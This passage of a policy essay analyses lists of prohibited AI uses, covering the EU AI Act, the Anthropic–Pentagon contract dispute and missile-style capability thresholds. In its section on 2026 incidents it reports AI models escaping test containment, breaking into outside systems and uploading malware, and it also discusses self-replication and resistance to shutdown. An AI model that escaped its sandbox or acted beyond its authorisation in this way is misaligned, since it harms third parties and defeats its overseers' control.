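| (a) | Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
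| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same harm test |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Legal with that person's explicit consent |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | Exempts people with a legal right to do so, such as police |
| (c) | Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment |
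| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building face databases by untargeted scraping | None |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | Labelling of lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
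| (h) | Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Three purposes, with prior authorisation |

The original entries have applied since 2 February 2025 and the new ones since 2 December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action in the list's first year.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI says that states should not use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time. The Recommendation is not legally binding and does not define either practice.

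The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is binding but contains no list of prohibited uses. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that makes the assessment and bans nothing has complied. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date of entry into force after Albania signed in June.

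The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit organisations launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed. The campaign endorses no specific prohibition but publishes examples, and it has expanded them since the launch. Six examples concern uses:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches
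- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving users into thinking that they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts

Another four concern what the campaign calls AI behaviours: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and resistance to being shut down.

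### What the entry forbids

Point (g) of Article 5 forbids a purpose. A company may analyse faces, but not to work out who is gay or belongs to a trade union. Such entries are short and don't restrict the technology itself, but enforcing them requires evidence of what someone was trying to learn. Small qualifications can also weaken them. Point (d) covers crime predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality, so a police force might avoid the ban by adding one other fact about each person.

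Point (a) forbids an effect, and a regulator must prove several things. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The advantage is that the entry covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can be in breach without intending that result.

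Point (ba) forbids an output, which is easier to check because a tester can ask the system for a picture and look at the result. Defining that output still takes a lot of drafting. The European Union had to explain that "realistic" excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies, that the person must be identifiable, and that changing the background of an existing intimate photo does not count. The picture also doesn't show whether the person consented, so a provider of a tool intended for such images needs some way to collect and demonstrate consent.

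An entry that prohibits an output works well when the output itself does the harm. For phishing emails and most questions about biology, an entry that prohibits a purpose works better, even though purpose is hard to prove.

### Who is bound, and what they must intend

Most entries in Article 5 prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they cover both sellers and users. Point (h) prohibits only use. A company can therefore sell a live face-recognition system to a police force without breaching that point, and the police breach it only if they use the system for a forbidden purpose.

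The 2026 amendment to the AI Act sets separate tests for providers (companies that offer a system under their own name) and deployers (organisations or people that use the system). A deployer breaches the new entries only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A provider is in breach if that is the system's intended purpose. It is also in breach if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

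Suppose a company sells a general photo editor with no filters, and users can undress anyone in a picture by typing a plain request. The seller is in breach even if it built the editor for holiday photos. A furniture shop that uses the editor for its catalogue is not in breach, but an advertising agency that uses it to undress an actress is. The agency would be in breach even if it had to trick a good filter first. The seller would then probably not be in breach, provided it corrected the weakness once someone reported it.

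The provider's test puts a capability-based rule inside a list of prohibited uses. The rule is limited because providers may not market the technical capability without safeguards, but the regulation's preamble states that they may still develop it. A treaty could apply the same test to biological weapons. States would forbid anyone to offer a model if real help with such a weapon was a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards were inadequate. This test is stricter than the "feasible precautions" of the blinding laser protocol, because an outsider can try to reproduce the result. It is also fairer to developers than a duty to block every harmful request.

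Neither test works well for a supplier who, like the Dutch chemical trader Frans van Anraat, knows what a customer plans but doesn't share the aim. An AI treaty could cover such suppliers by forbidding anyone to provide a system or service "knowing that" the recipient intends a listed use. Suppliers could escape that ban by asking no questions, so drafters may want to add "or having reason to know".

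The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves another gap. It excludes people who use a system in a purely personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photo is not a deployer. Criminal law may still apply, and the amendment expressly preserves it. A treaty would have to oblige its parties to criminalise this conduct.

Treaties must also specify how far their duties extend to companies. Under the Framework Convention, a party can apply the treaty's obligations to private actors or address their activities through "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. This flexibility probably helped the treaty attract signatures, but a company could face quite different duties in two countries that had accepted the same text.

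### Exceptions

An exception to a prohibition can depend on the purpose of the use or on a procedure. One exception based on purpose lets employers use AI to infer their workers' emotions for "medical or safety reasons". An employer that wants to monitor call-centre staff for anger could try to describe this as a safety measure, and no outside body has to approve the use beforehand.

The exceptions to point (h) are much stricter. Police may use live biometric identification only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, or to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must first permit this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. If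 the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data and results.

This procedure leaves records that someone can inspect later, but it is harder to copy into a worldwide treaty because some governments control the courts that would grant approval. Drafters could require parties to publish the number of authorisations and refusals each year, which would at least raise questions about countries whose courts never refuse.

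Lists also need an exception for testing. Point (bb) allows a "without right" defence where national law provides one, and the European Union explains that this can cover police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. Without this defence, a tester who checked an image model's safeguards might commit the offence the safeguards are meant to prevent. An entry on biological weapons would need a similar exception, limited to approved testers, since a successful test could produce dangerous instructions.

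### The military and national security exclusion

The largest exception in the AI Act is in Article 2(3), not Article 5. It excludes from the Act systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity uses them, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. The exception therefore covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself.

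The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an intelligence service and the police share a face-recognition system, the system no longer serves exclusively national security purposes, and the Act should apply at least to the police's use. But the opening of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, omits "exclusively". The exclusion also covers national security but not public security, and Verfassungsblog points out that the two are hard to separate. A service that watches a protest for signs of terrorism could plausibly claim either purpose.

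The Framework Convention has similar gaps. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international human rights law. UNESCO's sentence on surveillance has no such exclusion, perhaps because it is not binding.

Applying the AI Act's exclusion to the *Global Call*'s six examples of uses would remove nuclear launch decisions completely, nearly everything about autonomous weapons, surveillance by intelligence agencies, and mass persuasion by military propaganda units. The remaining uses would mostly involve companies, police forces and ordinary criminals. They are worth regulating, but states could regulate most of them at home without a treaty.

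Recital 24 bases the EU's exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. That reason doesn't apply to a treaty, because the states negotiating it already have authority over their own armies and intelligence services and can agree to limit them, though many won't want to. A compromise might exclude foreign intelligence and conduct in armed conflict, where the law of war applies anyway, but still cover a government's surveillance of its own population. Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons would need separate entries that expressly override the exclusion.

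### Entries on what a system does

Some entries on the proposed lists restrict how an AI system behaves rather than how people use it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, words a restriction on surveillance both as a rule on use and as a rule on behaviour. A rule on use allows a system that could watch a public street but forbids anyone to deploy it for mass surveillance. A rule on behaviour requires developers to build an AI agent that will never track the neighbours' movements, even if a user asks it to. The behavioural rule still works when the user ignores the law, but it also stops a householder from using the agent to find out who is stealing parcels, which may be legal.

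Self-replication is a clearer case. The *Global Call*'s example would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The developer would be in breach as soon as such a system existed, even if it never made a copy, so this is both a capability-based rule and a development rule. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* similarly states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. It places the burden on developers to show that their systems would not cross this line.

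A drafter who wants to prevent self-replication has three quite different options:

- "No person shall direct an AI system to copy itself onto computers without their owners' permission." This is a use-based rule. It doesn't cover a system that copies itself without instructions.
- "No developer shall deploy an AI system that copies itself without authorisation in the agreed tests." This is a rule on observed behaviour. A system might behave well in the tests and differently afterwards.
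- "No developer shall build an AI system able to copy itself without authorisation." This covers the danger most fully. It may also cover any competent agent with access to its own weights and a rented server.

Under the third wording, a system's ability to replicate depends partly on what its owner has connected it to. Drafters should therefore specify what access testers must assume, and whether a system counts as unable to copy itself if a security barrier prevents it from doing so.

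Other behaviours are harder to define. The OECD article contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking". It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. This definition might still cover an agent that rents more computing power to finish a job its user assigned. In general, the article advises describing some conduct that is definitely acceptable and some that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the area between them. A treaty could do this in an annex of examples.

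The *Global Call*'s "termination principle" would prohibit developing AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately once they lose control of them. Although it doesn't mention open-weight models, it could be read to ban them, because nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public. It could also be read to allow them, because each owner can switch off their own copy. States should settle the question openly rather than leave it to whoever interprets the treaty.

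The *Global Call* separates uses from behaviours, but lists of unacceptable risks often mix them. For instance, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers both loss of control, which is a behaviour, and lethal autonomous weapons, which are a use. Mixing them hardly matters in a public campaign, but a treaty should put behaviours in a separate part, with their own tests and duties on developers, because a ban addressed to users would not reach the developers who can prevent those behaviours.

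### Who may add an entry

The EU's list of prohibited AI uses is harder to change than its list of high-risk uses, which remain legal under conditions. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add high-risk uses through a delegated act, a faster procedure in which Parliament and the member states can object but don't have to pass a new law. Only legislation can change the prohibitions, which are in Article 5.

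The Commission must still review the prohibitions every year. It looks for new practices that undermine EU values or fundamental rights and that neither the list nor other EU laws adequately cover. Most of the member states it consulted for the first review saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience with the list. One suggested considering AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, but flagged it for monitoring.

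According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the two new prohibitions were not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states, introduced them in its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content. They became law in July and took effect in December. This is fast for legislation, but the EU can pass such laws by majority, whereas the parties to a treaty that required unanimous consent might never have added them.

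Proposals for AI treaties usually include a way to update computing limits. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty whose parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Adding a prohibited use is a bigger step than adjusting a number, because it could make a party's existing programme illegal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the schedules can be changed through a simplified procedure, in which a recommendation from the executive council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. Changing the basic prohibition requires a full amendment.

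An AI treaty could likewise keep the forbidden purposes in its main text and use an annex that is easier to change for examples, technical definitions and the types of system that companies must report. An urgent new prohibition could apply provisionally to the parties that accept it. The treaty should also include a clause like Article 5(8), which preserves prohibitions in other laws, so that nobody can argue that an unlisted use must be legal.

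### One entry in three drafts

Suppose the parties want to ban mass surveillance and begin with UNESCO's idea:

> Draft 1: No party shall use AI systems for mass surveillance.

The word "shall" makes the draft's ban mandatory, whereas UNESCO's version only recommends. But a government can still call a mass surveillance programme crime prevention, or insist that it is targeted because the computer searches for particular faces among the millions it scans. The draft also leaves unclear whether some harmless activities are banned, such as a railway station monitoring all its passengers to count them and prevent a crush, without trying to identify them.

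The next draft replaces the label with a description of what the state does:

> Draft 2: No party shall use an AI system to identify people in public places, or to analyse their private communications, unless the party has specific grounds to suspect each of them of a serious crime.

Under Draft 2, a government can no longer avoid the prohibition by renaming its programme. The draft also covers more than point (h) of Article 5, which is limited to live identification by law enforcement. Police who searched stored footage the next day would probably violate Draft 2 but not the EU's ban. The station can still count passengers. However, the draft now prohibits a search for an abducted child, who is not suspected of anything, and perhaps the airport gates that compare travellers' faces with their passports. It also lets the government buy the results from a company that does the scanning itself.

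> Draft 3: No party shall carry out the activities in Draft 2 or obtain their results from others. Each party shall forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to carry them out, or to supply a system that makes them a foreseeable outcome and lacks adequate safeguards. A court may authorise a search for a missing person or for someone who poses an imminent threat to life.

This closes the purchasing loophole and stops companies from exporting surveillance systems without safeguards. The court exception allows the search for the child again, but the airport gates still need their own exception. The duty now also covers private companies, which creates a new problem. An email provider analyses millions of private messages to remove spam, without suspecting their senders. General-purpose models that can recognise faces or summarise large collections of messages would also need safeguards, even when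 a museum or a law firm uses them.

| Activity | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police scan every face in a city and call it crime prevention | Unclear | Banned | Banned |
| Police buy the same results from a company | Unclear | Allowed | Banned |
| Police scan crowds for an abducted child | Unclear | Banned | Allowed if a court agrees |
| A station counts passengers without identifying them | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
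| A private email provider filters spam | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

An exemption for processing that is necessary for a service people have requested would permit the spam filter. The exemption would have to bar the provider from passing its analysis to the government, or it would reopen the purchasing loophole. All three drafts would also need to state that they apply to intelligence services. If the treaty contained a general national security exclusion like the AI Act's, a government could continue the scanning under any of the drafts by transferring it from its police to its intelligence agency.

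## What prohibited-use lists have achieved and where they fail

Two prohibited-use lists now have a record to judge. The first is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which regulators have barely begun to enforce. The second is a list of just two prohibited uses in the AI company Anthropic's terms for supplying its model Claude to the US Department of Defense. The department refused to accept the list and replaced Claude.

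### The EU's list so far

The prohibitions in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, so for 18 months companies were bound by a list that no regulator could enforce. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that member states were still designating the authorities that would enforce the prohibitions.

Three kinds of authority now enforce the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, and the EU's data protection supervisor handles those that EU institutions use. The AI Office has also opened channels for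 complaints and whistleblowers.

Enforcement of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has produced few results. Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 or ordered a product off the market.

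This doesn't prove the list has failed. Four months is a short time for a regulator to finish a case, and the first large fine under the EU's data protection law came about eight months after it took effect. Some companies may also have dropped a product, or never launched it, because of the ban. But nobody outside those companies can tell how often this happened, and there would also be no cases if companies were breaking the rules undetected.

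Regulators have used older laws against some of these practices instead. Before Article 5 banned scraping faces from the internet, several data protection authorities had fined the American company Clearview AI for doing it. On 2 December 2026, when the ban on "nudification" apps took effect, the European Commission announced that it had sent Google, Apple and Meta requests for information about the apps under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that most people find these apps through app stores and search engines. Those services neither make the apps nor use them, so the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for large platforms, was probably the quicker route.

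The first formal cases under the AI Act may rely on its duties for developers of general-purpose models rather than its list of prohibited practices. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office is preparing proceedings against the two companies because their models attacked outside organisations during tests. The maximum fine for breaching the developer duties is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 7% for a prohibited practice.

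### Two clauses in a military contract

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a list of prohibited uses can restrain a military. Article 5 of the EU AI Act never has, because it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The facts below come mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

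Anthropic could not enforce either clause by technical means or see what the military asked Claude to do, so it relied on the military to comply. A monitoring tool in the government version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording to be added to all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on fighting without human control and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, given the cost of a mistake. On surveillance, he said "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing statutes had not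 anticipated.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later noted that the second threat implied Claude was essential to national security.

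Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The department still wanted a deal. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, the Pentagon's lead negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

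That official, Emil Michael, had justified the label in a four-page memorandum, and two of his complaints matter to anyone drafting a use list. One was that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, which would have required officers to phone a company during a war. A treaty should leave decisions about exceptions to a court or a public authority.

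The other complaint was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. The evidence was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. An AI company that can't see how a customer uses its model can only find out by asking, and the Pentagon treated the question as a sign of hostility.

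### What the other companies accepted, and the strikes on Iran

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This restriction is weak because the Pentagon can change its own policy. After public criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement within days to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei had told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater", though he runs a competing company. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording for classified work before the deadline.

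American and Israeli strikes on Iran began hours after the president's order. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The phase-out period allowed this use. It probably didn't breach Anthropic's terms as long as people chose what to strike, because the clauses prohibited autonomous killing but not helping an officer find targets. Many people who supported the two clauses may have assumed that these terms kept Claude further from the fighting. Anthropic had no means of checking whether its terms were followed.

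By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, Michael told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok. Anthropic's refusal therefore inconvenienced the Pentagon for only some months. The disruption would have been much greater if the same two clauses had bound every capable supplier, which is one argument for putting them in a treaty or a statute.

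### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
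| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and gave it no proper hearing | The department had enough evidence that relying on Claude was a security risk |
| Status | Still in effect after the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The judges differed most about what Anthropic might do next. The California court found no evidence that the company could access a model already running on military systems. Anthropic could not alter such a model or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. The Washington majority was more worried about future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government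 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. I find this the better reading of a law about sabotage, since a saboteur doesn't normally announce restrictions during contract talks. But the majority's ruling stands for now, so a company that trains its model to refuse prohibited tasks risks exclusion from US military work, even though such training enforces a use list more reliably than a contract can.

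The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the two clauses. The California court, which found for Anthropic on nearly everything, protected the company's right to criticise the government but said that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The government can therefore still buy a model without restrictions.

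A contract is an imperfect stand-in for a treaty. The Pentagon objected partly that a private company should not decide how an army fights, and a treaty between governments would avoid that problem. A treaty would also bind America's rivals. But the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons at the UN in the same year, so it was probably concerned about more than who made the rules.

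### What a list can still do

The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording makes public prohibitions more important, which neither side in the dispute intended. Contracts with that wording take their limits from the law, and suppliers have stopped adding their own. If Congress banned AI surveillance of Americans without individual suspicion, the ban would limit every such contract at once, including those with suppliers that never asked for it. A treaty could have the same effect once a state had written it into national law.

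Lists also give people a common standard to argue from. Anthropic's two entries were short enough for the public to remember, and OpenAI had to explain its own agreement by reference to the same two uses. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington court supporting Anthropic, a competitor, as did retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Some of Anthropic's other supporters, such as free-speech groups, were probably more concerned about the retaliation than about weapons.

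In ordinary commerce, a list of prohibited uses makes blame easier to assign. Without one, a woman whose former partner's company sells fake nude images of her would have to fit her complaint into laws on privacy, defamation or data protection. Under the AI Act's new prohibition, she can complain to a regulator or go to court, and the seller can't argue that nobody knew such a product was unacceptable. This helps only if she can identify the seller and a court can reach it. Clearview, for example, has disputed that European data protection law applies to it.

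### Harms that the list leaves out

Prohibited-use lists lag behind the harms they address. The EU banned nudification systems in December 2026, nearly a year after Grok users had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended for malware, but the Commission set the suggestion aside. Two months later, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of a company that had nothing to do with the model's test. The proposed ban would not have helped, because it covered only systems intended for malware, and OpenAI had not built its general-purpose model for that.

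A list also can't bind a state that acts in secret. In the Anthropic case, the company could not see the requests made to its own model, and the customer could classify both the work and the evidence. If the Pentagon had signed the two clauses and then ignored them, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, and foreign governments would have known even less.

### When nobody chose the harm

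Use-based rules apply only when a person has used a system for some purpose. In summer 2026, several AI models did serious and unlawful things that no person had asked for.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to Faisal, the models exploited flaws in the environment to escape, then used a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian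 Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models.

Anthropic attributed its incidents only partly to the configuration mistake. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and recklessly carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Suppose a treaty had already prohibited people from using an AI system to break into a computer without its owner's permission. The testers asked for attacks, but on targets they believed were simulated. They did not intend to harm Hugging Face or anyone else, so they would not be guilty under a prohibition that requires intent or knowledge. The treaty couldn't punish the models either, although they carried out the break-in.

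A better prohibited-use list could regulate how developers test models, since testers are users too. It could include the rule "No developer shall test a model's hacking skills on a system connected to the internet." This is still a use-based rule, because it governs what people do with the model. It would have covered Anthropic's tests if it applied to mistakes as well as deliberate acts. OpenAI's tests are harder to cover because the environment was meant to be isolated, and the connection existed only because the models found a way out. A developer could follow the rule in good faith and still have the same incident if the model was better at escaping than the engineers were at containing it. The strength of containment needed depends on what the model can do, so a rule that dealt properly with this case would have to refer to the model's capabilities.

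The EU's duties on general-purpose models require developers of the most advanced models to address risks that include cyber offence and loss of control, whatever their customers want to use the models for. That is presumably why the AI Office is preparing its cases under those duties. The cases may not succeed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt over whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident fits neither category well. The office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

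Use-based rules still have a role after an escaped model breaks into a server. Ordinary negligence law may make the developer pay for the damage, and the victim doesn't need to show that anyone intended the break-in. Compensation is adequate when the server can be repaired, but it would be little help if the model had disabled a hospital.

### Whether stigma can replace inspectors

Supporters of use lists can answer that states have often obeyed prohibitions nobody could check. The blinding laser protocol has no inspectors and no known violations, and most governments have never wanted biological weapons. On this view, governments avoid a practice to protect their reputation once enough people consider it shameful, and a list helps by defining exactly which practices are shameful.

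Landmines are a fair test of this because, unlike blinding lasers, they were cheap, common and useful. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no routine inspections, yet its parties have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but for many years it hardly used them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, however, the United States decided to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and by early 2026 five European neighbours of Russia had left the treaty. The stigma changed what governments did for a quarter of a century, but it weakened when they thought they needed the weapon.

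Mines are also visible. Journalists and doctors can count the people they injure, and investigators can often work out who made them. Surveillance leaves no such trace. The US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years, with a secret court's approval, until Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. After a strong public reaction, an appeals court found in 2015 that the law didn't authorise the programme, and Congress ended it that year. Stigma worked in this case, but only after a leak, and it took a court and a legislature to change the policy. A government without either could have waited for the criticism to pass.

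The two uses Anthropic prohibits already show signs of some stigma. Officials argued that the restrictions were unnecessary or that no company should impose them, but Hegseth didn't argue in public for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI, which has customers and employees to lose, also responded to public criticism faster than the Pentagon did. Stigma may therefore restrain suppliers more than armies, and suppliers matter as long as few companies can build the best models.

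Of the proposed bans, I expect stigma to help most with the one on AI control over nuclear launches, because leaders already fear the practice and gain little from it. Autonomous weapons are more like mines, because they are useful in the wars armies expect to fight. The wreckage of a drone also may not show whether a person or a computer chose its target. I expect stigma to have almost no effect on offensive hacking, since many governments already do it and deny it.

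Stigma is least useful against the break-ins, because nobody decided to do anything shameful. It can still embarrass developers into building better test environments, but it can also discourage them from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published an account of its own four incidents and is now one of the two companies that the AI Office is preparing to charge.

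## Writing a rule on capabilities

A treaty meant to prevent break-ins like those of 2026 would have to cover models that can escape from a test, whatever their intended use. Its drafters would need to choose a trigger, meaning the fact about a model that brings it under the rule. They could use a quantity that tends to rise with ability, such as the amount of computation used in training. They could instead set a threshold score on a test of the ability itself, or name a trait, such as the capacity to deceive people, and leave regulators and courts to decide which models have it.

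### The missile line and the space rockets

Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is a political understanding, not a treaty, and now has 35 members. Its strictest controls apply to any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders estimated that a simple nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kg and that 300 km was the distance that mattered in the smallest likely theatres of war. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting such systems, whatever the buyer wants them for.

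An official can apply the line with a calculation. Members count what a missile could do if its owner traded payload for range. A missile that carries 600 kg for only 280 km therefore falls under the strict controls if it could carry 500 kg for 320 km.

Manufacturers can do the same calculation. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile has a stated range of 280 km and payload of 480 kg. The threshold also missed chemical and biological warheads, which can weigh much less than 500 kg. In 1993, six years after adopting a rule based purely on capability, the members added controls on lighter missiles. They also added a purpose test, a presumption against exporting any missile that the buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction.

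Space rockets were harder to regulate. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can easily carry 500 kg for 300 km, so the threshold covers practically all of them. The regime's guidelines say that members don't mean to impede national space programmes, provided these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but nearly every space programme could. India used the first stage of a satellite launcher in its Agni missile, which it first tested in 1989. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and a Russian company over a sale of rocket engines, although the engines were poorly suited to missiles because their extremely cold fuel takes a long time to load. Russia eventually sold finished engines but not the technology to make them. Governments could use the threshold to identify which rockets to worry about, but they still had to decide how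 far to trust each buyer.

Rules on capabilities are harder to write for AI than for missiles, for two reasons. A missile's range and payload are the dangerous capabilities themselves, and both can be measured, but nobody has a unit for how much an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon. The physics of lifting 500 kg also doesn't change, while the computation needed to produce a given AI capability keeps falling.

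### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold, a legal trigger set at a number of arithmetic operations. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can contest the presumption, but it has to make the case that its model lacks these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The presumption has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce the attached duties since August 2026. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act but appears not to have done so.

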